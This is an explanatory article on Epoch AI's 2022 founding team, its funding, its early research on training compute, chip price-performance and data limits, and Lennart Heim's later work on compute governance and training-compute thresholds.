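# Epoch AI's founding team of 2022 and where its early members went

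## Who founded Epoch AI, and who paid for it?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that gathers data on artificial intelligence and uses it to forecast how the technology will develop. Seven people founded it in 2022: Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos, Tamay Besiroglu, Anson Ho, Edu Roldán, Lennart Heim and Marius Hobbhahn. Its staff maintain public databases of AI models, chips and data centers, test new models, and write reports that governments, investors, journalists and AI companies use. Some of the founders later became better known for other work. Heim went into AI policy, and Hobbhahn set up Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems covertly pursue unintended goals.

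The group became known for measuring training compute, the total arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. By 2022, training the largest models took close to a trillion trillion FLOP. Developers run most of this arithmetic on expensive chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), so training compute is also a rough guide to how much money and hardware went into a model.

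Early in 2022 nobody could say with much confidence how fast training compute was growing. Two researchers at OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, had studied 15 systems and found that it doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued in 2021 that growth had since stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compared these results in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. The gap mattered to anyone planning grants or rules, because a foundation can wait if it expects slow progress but not if it expects a doubling every few months. In *Announcing Epoch*, Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) gave the new organization the task of working out when and how transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They thought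 grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers all needed the answer.

### A spreadsheet and its volunteers

In his first year of university, Sevilla returned to his old high school in Torrejón de Ardoz, an industrial suburb of Madrid, to give a talk on rationality and artificial intelligence. Villalobos was a student in the audience. Henshall (2024) reports in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a profile for TIME, that Sevilla began a PhD at the University of Aberdeen in 2020, when the pandemic kept him indoors. He noticed that no one was systematically tracking trends in machine learning, and he and Villalobos began to spend their spare hours going through academic papers and noting what had gone into each model.

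They first counted parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Parameters were easy to estimate, though Sevilla conceded in an early call for help, *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, that they were hardly the most important thing to know about a system. He asked volunteers for about an hour a week, and anyone who could work out the parameter count of a standard image-recognition network from its design was qualified. The two looked for papers with more than 1,000 citations or systems that had beaten the previous best result by more than 10 percent. They also included systems of historical importance, a criterion they called subjective.

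By the summer of 2021 Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón had released what they believed was the largest public dataset of its kind, and Sevilla asked for more people to help. They would come to a weekly meeting, read assigned papers and fill in a spreadsheet. The credits for the 2021 dataset list nine people, including every future founder of Epoch except Roldán. The other three are Cerón, Matthew Burtell and Amogh Nanjajjar.

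Sevilla put his PhD on hold to work on the project. In February 2022 the six published *Compute Trends*, which covered 123 systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. Epoch did not exist yet, and the byline lists the six under separate institutions: Sevilla at Aberdeen, Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, Ho at St Andrews, Besiroglu at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Hobbhahn at Tübingen and Villalobos at the Complutense University of Madrid. The paper did well online, and Sevilla began looking for donors.

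In April 2022 the group met for a retreat, decided to become an organization, and chose the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll. Epoch therefore dates its founding to April, although it was publicly announced on June 27, the month of its first large grant. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* gives a short history of the organization that goes back to the volunteers of 2021.

### The founders and the first hires

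Sevilla became director. He had studied mathematics and computer engineering at the Complutense University of Madrid, was a research affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and had co-founded Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("Global Catastrophic Risks"), a Spanish-language group. Besiroglu, the associate director, worked on the economics of computing. He had been a researcher at MIT's Future Tech Lab and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had led strategy at the forecasting platform Metaculus, and had consulted for the British government.

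Villalobos and Ho were staff researchers. Villalobos had trained in mathematics and computer science and worked for a time as a software engineer before turning to AI. Ho had studied physics at St Andrews. Roldán was the software engineer, and his full biography on an early version of Epoch's announcement page was "Eduardo does some programming."

Heim and Hobbhahn had looser ties. Heim was a strategy specialist who worked out what Epoch's findings meant for AI policy, but his main employer was GovAI. There he worked on compute governance, which uses access to computing power, or information about it, as a policy tool. (Epoch has since edited the page, and the current version lists his later post at the think tank RAND.) Hobbhahn was a research fellow who built models of when advanced AI might arrive and how quickly it would then improve.

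The byline of a second joint paper, *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, July 2022), is the best guide to who worked where that summer. Everyone on it gave Epoch as an affiliation, but only Villalobos and Ho gave no other. Sevilla still listed Aberdeen, Besiroglu MIT, Heim GovAI and Hobbhahn Tübingen. A byline is weak evidence about working hours, and Sevilla's PhD was on pause, but the pattern fits Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, which gives a staff of 13 doing the work of nine full-time employees.

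By then the founders had hired Keith Wynroe, who had worked in quantitative finance and then at the Forethought Foundation, as research manager. They had also hired three staff researchers to join Villalobos and Ho. Matthew Barnett, a computer science graduate from Berkeley, wanted a clearer picture of how AI would change the world over the coming decades. Ben Cottier came from Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, to study how AI capabilities spread from one developer to another and how much each input contributes to progress. David Atkinson, a former software engineer, was interested in forecasting and in how models work internally. Jenny Xiao, a PhD candidate at Columbia, was a research fellow studying the American and Chinese AI industries.

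Ege Erdil was an undergraduate at Middle East Technical University in Turkey when he became Epoch's technical advisor. David Owen, later one of its senior researchers, isn't listed with the others on the early page, so he probably joined after them.

Everyone worked remotely, and pay was modest by the standards of the AI industry. The first openings offered $60,000 to $80,000 a year. A later opening, for a data analyst to read papers and keep the databases clean, offered $60,000 to $70,000.

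### The money

Open Philanthropy was funding Sevilla's work before Epoch existed. Since renamed Coefficient Giving, it is a large American grantmaker that mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021 Sevilla held a Marie Curie grant, a form of European Union research funding, but in the acknowledgments of *Compute Trends* he named Open Philanthropy as his funder. Heim did some of his work on that paper on a summer fellowship from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

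The first grant to Epoch itself, $1.96 million for general support, came in June 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Epoch was not yet a separate legal entity. Rethink Priorities, an established nonprofit, acted as its fiscal sponsor, which meant holding Epoch's money and handling its legal affairs. Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team also helped run Epoch's operations.

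In its first impact report Epoch asked donors for $6.07 million over two years, starting in October 2023. Open Philanthropy gave more than that. It paid $188,558 in February 2023 toward "worldview investigations" related to AI, and in April it granted another $6.9 million, some $850,000 above the whole sum that Epoch had requested. Further grants followed, and Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists them all:

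| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | Worldview investigations |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centers |
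| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The date of the $4.1 million grant is in doubt. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, dates it to February 2025 in *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* and says it was to last two years.

The nine grants total about $47.8 million. Epoch gives figures for roughly $2.2 million in other donations, with the largest shares from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a donor named Likith Govindaiah. One funder has therefore supplied about 96 percent of the listed total. Its share of Epoch's income is smaller, because the list omits gifts under $70,000 and gives no amounts for paying clients. The clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU AI Office, the British government and the hedge fund Bridgewater.

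Judging by 2025, client fees have not done much to reduce Epoch's reliance on Coefficient Giving. In its impact report for that year, Epoch AI (2026) reported raising $10.3 million from donors and collaborators. Coefficient Giving provided more than four-fifths of that total if its April 2025 grant counted toward the year in full. Epoch had 21 full-time staff and spent $5 million in 2025. At that rate, the October 2026 grant alone would cover more than four years of spending.

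Epoch left Rethink Priorities early in 2025 and became an independent charity with its own board.

### One funder

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, advised Epoch from the start, as did Neil Thompson of MIT. Epoch's first publications on forecasting included two guides by Ho to existing models of when transformative AI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra had developed one of those models and Davidson the other, both for Open Philanthropy. When Epoch formed its board in 2025, the four members were Cotra, Davidson, Sevilla and Epoch's head of operations, María de la Lama.

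The funder also uses Epoch's research. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, said in a testimonial for the 2025 impact report that AI timelines were "a key crux" for its AI grantmaking. He added that his team had often used parameter values from Epoch's reports when updating its analysis of timelines.

This could go wrong even if everyone reports their numbers honestly. Suppose Davidson's way of modeling AI progress influences what Epoch chooses to measure, Epoch's measurements inform Coefficient Giving's timelines, and those timelines help determine how much money goes to groups like Epoch. If funder and grantee then agree about the future, their agreement is poor evidence that either is right, since they may have started from the same assumptions.

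Critics have made a broader version of this criticism against Open Philanthropy. The post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* describes a prevailing view there, before ChatGPT, that advanced AI was probably more than 30 years away and that the chance of ruin was below 10 percent. It then asks for evidence that anyone who expected advanced AI sooner, or thought ruin more likely, ever controlled substantial funding.

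This criticism doesn't fit Epoch very well. Henshall reported that one of Epoch's models gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033, far sooner than in the view the critics describe, and the personal predictions of its staff ranged from a decade to a century away. Coefficient Giving also doesn't seem to require agreement about risk. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that the organization was "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI would turn out well for society and that its staff were split. The largest grant came sixteen months later.

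Epoch has responded to worries about its funding mostly with commitments. It publicly names its larger donors and its clients, does not lobby or recommend policies, and seeks full editorial independence when it takes on a partner. These rules protect its findings better than its choice of what to study, which is probably where a dominant funder has the most influence. The stronger safeguard is that Epoch publishes its data, so anyone who distrusts a trend in training compute can download the figures and fit the line again. Forecasts that rest on judgment are harder to check this way.

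In June 2022 a reader of Sevilla and colleagues' announcement post asked whether publicity about ever-larger models might encourage companies to build them. Sevilla replied in the comments that any staff member could object to a planned publication. If the staff could not agree, they would consult "trusted partners", whom he did not name. They also shared some unpublished work privately. He recalled three serious discussions of this kind, none of which had substantially changed a publication. On at least three other occasions the group had dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic.

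Epoch has admitted one lapse over funding. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, and Epoch told the mathematicians who wrote its problems about OpenAI's money only if they asked. In 2025, Sevilla called this a mistake and promised that Epoch would disclose the source of funding to all future contributors.

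## What did the founding team's first studies find?

Training compute was doubling about every six months, but the computing speed that a dollar bought took about two and a half years to double. Two of the founders published the second figure in June 2022, four months after the paper on compute. If both figures are right, developers were roughly tripling their use of chips every year, by buying more of them or running them for longer.

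### Estimating training compute

Many papers on AI models don't report how much arithmetic the training took. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, described two ways to work it out. One is to count the operations. During training, a model handles each example in a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which gives the formula

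training compute ≈ 3 × FLOP per forward pass × number of examples × number of times through the data

The full guide on Epoch AI's site applies this to the Transformer, the 2017 Google model whose design most language models now share. A forward pass took about 310 million FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word). Google trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, for a total of about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

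The other method, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the utilization rate, which is the share of peak speed the chips reach in practice. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days (the number of chips times the days each ran) on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current rulebook for its database, multiplies this by the V100's peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, 86,400 seconds in a day and a utilization rate of 30%, and gets 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

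Utilization is the least certain figure because developers rarely publish it. Hobbhahn measured it on one type of GPU and found that most model designs used between 30% and 75% of the chip's peak speed. Two came out below 4%, probably because his software miscounted their operations. The guide uses 30% for large language models and 40% for all other models.

When the team tried both methods on the same models, the estimates usually agreed to within a factor of two. An error of that size hardly affects a trend that runs from about 10⁴ to 10²⁴ FLOP, but it matters more for trends over a few years. For recent commercial models, the errors can be much larger. Epoch now labels some of its estimates "speculative", meaning they could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. The GPT-4 estimate is one of these because it relies on secondhand reports of the model's hardware and training time.

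### Fitting the trend

Sevilla and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute estimates over time, because exponential growth appears as a straight line on that scale. If the line rises by *m* powers of ten a year, the doubling time is 0.301/*m* years, because 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. A slope of 0.6 therefore means a doubling about every six months. To estimate the slope's uncertainty, they refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the models, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between one half and two.

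They left out five of the 123 models as unusually small for their time. Their main results were:

| Period | Models in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all models | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The paper gives three different doubling times for the years before 2010: 21.3 months in this table, roughly 20 in the abstract and 18 in the conclusion. All three are close to Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth sped up after researchers took up deep learning and began training on GPUs. Starting the modern period in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes the result.

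Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI found a shorter doubling time, 3.4 months, mostly because of the years they studied. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to September 2012 through December 2017, they got 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Amodei and Hernandez had correctly measured an unusually fast period, but extending their trend into the 2020s would have badly overestimated growth.

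The founders favored the explanation that growth looked slower afterward because there were two trends, although a single trend could also have slowed. On their account, a few very expensive corporate projects began to follow a separate trend in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo. One of its successors, AlphaGo Zero, may have cost $35 million to train. An analysis that mixed such projects with ordinary models would overestimate growth at first and underestimate it later.

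The paper's shakiest claim was that the large models formed a separate category. The team picked these models by looking at the graph, then found a cutoff that reproduced their choice, which was 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models from around the same time. They named 13 systems, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, that could reasonably fall on either side. Lower cutoffs lengthened the large models' doubling time only slightly, from 10.3 months to 11.6 in the data since 2016, but that doesn't show that the category was real. The team wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction".

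They were right to be doubtful. Lyzhov's claim that growth had stalled depended on a comparison in which GPT-3, in 2020, seemed to have needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A later list from Epoch AI puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/300 of what that comparison implies. On that figure, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and there was no stall. The revision probably also undermines the 9.9-month trend, because a very high point near the start of a trend line makes growth look slower.

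Later models give a rough test of both trends. GPT-3, which came out in May 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch's estimate. Starting from GPT-3, a doubling every 5.7 months predicts 5.4 × 10²⁶ for July 2025, while a doubling every 9.9 months predicts 2.3 × 10²⁵, about 20 times too low. The faster trend's near-perfect match is partly luck, because these estimates are so uncertain. But GPT-4 also took about six times as much compute as the slower trend predicts, and Google's Gemini Ultra took about eight times as much.

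In a 2024 report published by Epoch AI, Sevilla and Roldán updated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for the period since 2010, up from 98. They found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. They also replaced the old category of large models with a simpler category, the ten models with the most training compute at any given time. Compute for these had grown 5.3-fold a year over the whole period and about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Under the old definition, they now estimated growth of 3.7-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold in the 2022 paper. Daniel Filan, interviewing Sevilla for AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), said the pace seemed "kind of insane" and asked whether any other important input in the economy was growing as fast.

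### What a dollar buys

Some of this growth came from better chips. Price-performance is the computing speed a dollar buys, measured here in FLOP/s per dollar of a chip's purchase price. Earlier estimates of its doubling time ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu set out to improve on these estimates in a June 2022 report for Epoch AI.

They merged two lists of GPUs, one of 223 chips from the Median Group, a research organization, and one of 413 from a 2019 paper by Sun and colleagues. After removing duplicates and chips from before 2006, they had 470 chips released by AMD, Intel and Nvidia up to 2021. They measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up 32 binary digits. They released their code but said they could not publish the data, so this result is harder to check than the one on training compute.

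| GPUs | Number | Doubling time of price-performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| Best price-performance in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 |

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu advised against forecasting AI with the figure for the chips that AI researchers actually use, because it depends on 26 chips and its wide interval includes the figure for all GPUs. They also suspected that researchers had been buying increasingly high-end chips. A lab that bought an average GPU in 2012 and one of the best available in 2020 would see an improvement that came partly from engineering progress and partly from its own willingness to spend more. The data fit this explanation, since the older machine learning chips were middling for their time and the newer ones were among the best. Hobbhahn and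 Besiroglu concluded that about 2.5 years was the most reliable estimate and that anything below two years or above three was implausible.

Cotra had assumed the same 2.5 years in her 2020 forecast. The measured improvement was far slower than "Huang's law", Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, though Huang was talking about raw speed, not speed per dollar.

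The study's main weakness is its reliance on 32-bit arithmetic. By 2022 big companies were often training models with 16-bit numbers, which chips can process much faster. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu checked 16-bit performance on 91 chips, found a similar doubling time, and concluded that the format made little difference to the trend. But switching formats brings a large one-time gain that a 32-bit trend leaves out. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimated that chips with special units for 16-bit arithmetic ran about eight times faster in that mode than in 32-bit mode. At the normal pace of progress, an eightfold gain would take about seven years. AI developers were therefore getting more for their money than the 2.5-year figure suggests.

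### Filling the gap

To compare the two trends, convert both to growth per year.

- Training compute of regular models, doubling every 5.7 months: 2^(12/5.7) ≈ 4.3-fold a year
- Price-performance, doubling every 2.46 years: 2^(1/2.46) ≈ 1.33-fold a year
- The gap: 4.3 / 1.33 ≈ 3.2-fold a year

A developer that spent the same amount on chips and trained for the same number of days each year could have increased its training compute by only a third annually. To keep up with the trend, its chip spending multiplied by its training time had to grow about 3.2-fold a year. Compute for the large models doubled every 9.9 months, or grew about 2.3-fold a year, which leaves 1.75-fold after dividing by 1.33. Both the 3.2-fold and 1.75-fold figures are somewhat too high, because faster number formats also contributed to the growth in compute.

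Epoch AI later found that, among the models with the most training compute since 2018, the number of chips per training run grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Together, more chips and longer training account for growth in training compute of about 2.6-fold a year. That figure is only loosely comparable with the 3.2-fold gap, because newer chips also cost more and many developers left out some details, but the measurements confirm that better hardware contributed the least of the three.

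### Both trends in late 2026

Training compute is still growing at about the pace the founders found. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold for this rate. For all notable models since 2010, it gives a headline rate of 4.4-fold a year but lists 4.7-fold in its table of results. These rates correspond to doubling times of 5.6 and 5.4 months, compared with 5.7 months in the 2022 paper.

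The most recent part of the trend is poorly documented. In mid-2026 the largest training run Epoch knew of was still Grok 4's, which was about a year old. At fivefold growth a year, a run five times as large should have appeared by then. Developers may simply be disclosing less.

There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. Training runs for leading language models have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. They could compensate with more chips, but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. So far the top companies have outpaced this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that their growth will depend much more on total chip production once that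 share is large.

Price-performance seems to be improving faster than the 2022 study found. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years.

The two results aren't directly comparable, however. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu counted every GPU model once, regardless of sales. The new analysis covers 24 AI chips and weights each by how much buyers spent on it, in constant dollars. A shift toward better chips therefore counts as progress, which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu wanted to exclude. Epoch also multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it handles per operation, so running twice as fast on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. And the series covers only three years. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to nearly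 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

A longer comparison also points to faster progress. By Epoch's bit-adjusted measure, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, again a doubling about every 1.7 years. Comparing two chips proves little on its own, though. Figures from MIT suggest that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's older estimate still holds for 32-bit arithmetic, and that AI developers did better by using other formats. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the raw speed of Nvidia's datacenter chips doubled every 1.67 years at 32 bits and every 1.43 years at 16 bits, while their prices doubled about every five years. Dividing speed by price gives a doubling time for performance per dollar of roughly 2.5 years at 32 bits and 2 years at 16.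 This calculation is crude, and the MIT group, which includes Neil Thompson, isn't fully independent of Epoch.

The gap between the trends is about as wide as before. Dividing fivefold annual growth in compute by 1.49 leaves growth of about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs on Epoch's dashboard.

### Ho's guides to two forecasts

Ho wrote a guide, published by Epoch AI, that used diagrams to explain Cotra's long draft report on her "biological anchors" model. Cotra treated compute as the main obstacle to transformative AI. She estimated how much compute training such a system would take, using several comparisons with biology, such as how much computation a human brain performs. She gave these comparisons 90% of the weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. She then estimated when someone could afford that much compute.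 Her answer depended partly on how quickly chips improve, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's result was a check on one of her assumptions.

The model in Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) needs much less information. Ho explained it in Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). Davidson treats each calendar year as one attempt to build artificial general intelligence, with a fixed but unknown chance of success. You choose a probability *p* for the first year of AI research, and each year of failure lowers your estimate. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failed years is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*). Someone who began at 1 in 100 would be at 1 in 150 after 50 years without success. The number of "virtual successes", which you also choose, controls how quickly the estimate falls. The result depends heavily on the choice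 of *p*.

### Running out of text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated when developers would have used all public human-written text to train language models. In the first version, from October 2022, they expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They gave a later date in their 2024 revision, which projects that models will be trained on roughly the whole stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

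To estimate the stock, they put the size of Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, each with around 7,000 bytes of text, at about four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10% to 40% of this text was usable, because developers throw away most web text for poor quality. But a model can learn from the same text several times, which they counted as multiplying the supply three- to fivefold. With both adjustments, the effective stock was about 400 trillion tokens.

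The largest training datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, datasets would grow 40-fold in a little over four years, which gives the date of 2028. Because the growth is exponential, even large errors in the estimated stock of text don't change the date much. If the web held twice as much usable text, the stock would last less than a year longer.

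At the end of 2026, the period covered by the forecast has only just begun, so it is too early to judge whether the forecast was right. The authors calculated that training a model on the entire stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 100 times the estimate for Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach that size in 2028. Companies that train small models on extra text, to make them cheaper to run, would use up the stock sooner. The authors also expected that progress could continue afterward if developers learned to train on AI-written text or to get more out of human-written text.

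## What did Lennart Heim do after Epoch?

Heim applied the founding team's work on training compute to policy, mostly at other organizations. According to Lawfare's *Lennart Heim*, he came to lead the research on compute governance at GovAI, his main employer when Epoch began. In January 2024 he moved to RAND, where he ran the compute team at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology and taught AI policy at its graduate school. He left in December 2025, and by May 2026 he was working independently in Washington on semiconductors and AI policy and advising governments and AI companies.

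Several profiles, including those titled *Lennart Heim* at GovAI and Just Security, still place him at RAND. They are out of date, since RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* gives the dates of his time there. He remains affiliated with GovAI as an adjunct fellow, and his two main papers of 2024 list GovAI as his affiliation although he had already started at RAND.

### The case for governing chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes his case most fully. It has 19 authors, five of whom were then at OpenAI. The paper begins by arguing that regulating only the use of AI is difficult because running one copy of a model takes few chips. A regulator can't hope to find every copy, and a thief who steals a model can run it beyond the reach of the law. Training a leading model, by contrast, takes thousands of specialized chips. A regulator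 who wants to act before a dangerous model exists therefore has to watch what goes into training: data, algorithms, skilled people or chips.

Chips are the easiest of these to find. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, like one Amazon's cloud division had announced, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Heim and Konstantin Pilz had estimated that only about 140 data centers worldwide were above 100 megawatts in 2023.

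Chips are also easier to withhold. Whoever holds a chip can cut off its users, and two customers can't use the same capacity at once. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for almost nothing, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Computing power is easier to measure too, because a chip has a known speed, while nobody has a good measure of talent. Few companies make the best chips. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-center GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

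In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours, Heim guessed that fewer than 100 organizations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering over 1,000 chips for months at a time. He wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. Cloud companies could supply much of the information because they know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which is most of what the hardware method of estimating training compute requires. They generally can't see what their customers are computing, which is why Netflix is willing to run on the servers of its competitor Amazon.

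Sastry and colleagues warned that monitoring could expose private data or trade secrets, and that the power to cut off computing could entrench large companies or authoritarian governments. Some specialized models may be dangerous despite needing little compute, and countries that can't buy chips have reason to smuggle them or build their own. Even when a data center is visible in satellite images, it is hard to tell which models it trains. Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale computing alone and reserving controls on chips for harms that regulators have to prevent in advance.

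They were most cautious about enforcing rules through the chips themselves, which the paper calls "highly speculative". In one scheme, each chip would carry a digital license that a regulator renewed periodically, and would slow down or stop if the license expired. In another, chips would communicate at full speed only within an approved group, so that nobody could link enough of them for a very large training run. A third would require several parties to approve a run cryptographically before it could start. A hacker who gained control of a remote off switch could also disable computing that people depend on.

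Heim told Wiblin that policymakers "just always love hardware" and that he had to explain how insecure it is. He suspected that someone with $100 million could buy a way into an iPhone, despite the years of work on its security. He preferred to reuse security technology that experts had already tested, and to keep chips in cloud data centers, where customers can't physically tamper with them and the operator can end access at any time. He said chips are much harder to control once they have gone abroad.

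### Training-compute thresholds

Governments have mostly used compute more simply, by applying a rule to every model trained with more than a set amount of it. Heim defended this practice with Leonie Koessler, a colleague at GovAI, but only for a limited purpose. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), they reasoned that more training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, that fewer errors tend to mean more capabilities, and that more capable models tend to pose more risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, so they called compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

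In their view, a threshold should therefore act as a first filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look. Further evaluation, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. A developer that shows its model is safe should be able to drop precautions it took at the start. EU law already takes a similar approach to online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society.

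Capability tests track risk better than training compute does, but they make a poor first filter. They are expensive, experts disagree about how to run them, and a developer can tune a model to do badly on them. They also can't be run until there is a model to test, whereas a developer can calculate training compute in advance. Heim and Koessler recommended calculating it with the operation-counting method from the guide that Heim had written with Sevilla and others. Compute also tracks cost, so using it as the first filter spares small companies. They estimated that chip time would cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶.

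| Rule | Threshold | Status | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Report safety incidents; developers with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Tell the government about training plans, security measures and test results |

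Under the EU's rules, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. Heim and Koessler thought both these rules and the US executive order mostly fit their idea of using a threshold as a filter.

### Does a fixed number go stale?

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit lab, argued in 2024 that compute was a poor guide to risk and that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. Better algorithms get the same performance from less compute, so a model below the threshold may eventually have the capabilities that worried regulators. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it use more compute when it answers a question. Heim and Koessler cited estimates, one of them by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch, that such improvements can match a 5- to 20-fold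 increase in training compute.

Even so, they advised regulators to count only pre-training, the main run. Later training usually added about 1% to the total. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was 14%. They also thought later improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations, and suggested that a regulator worried about this could set the threshold ten times lower.

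The advice to ignore later training is outdated. When xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as for pre-training. A rule that counted only pre-training would have missed about half the total. California's law counts later training, and the preamble to the EU's act says it should be counted. Neither number includes the compute a model uses to answer questions.

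Heim and Koessler replied that regulators should update the threshold as algorithms improve, although it isn't obvious in which direction. Lowering it would keep up with better algorithms but bring in more startups and academics, who are least able to handle the paperwork. Experience might also show that models just above the threshold are harmless, which would be a reason to raise it. They suggested that a threshold could instead move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute of the largest known model. The EU's act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold for better algorithms and "increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspected that including hardware was a misunderstanding, because cheaper hardware lets more companies reach 10²⁵ operations but doesn't make a model trained with that much compute any more dangerous.

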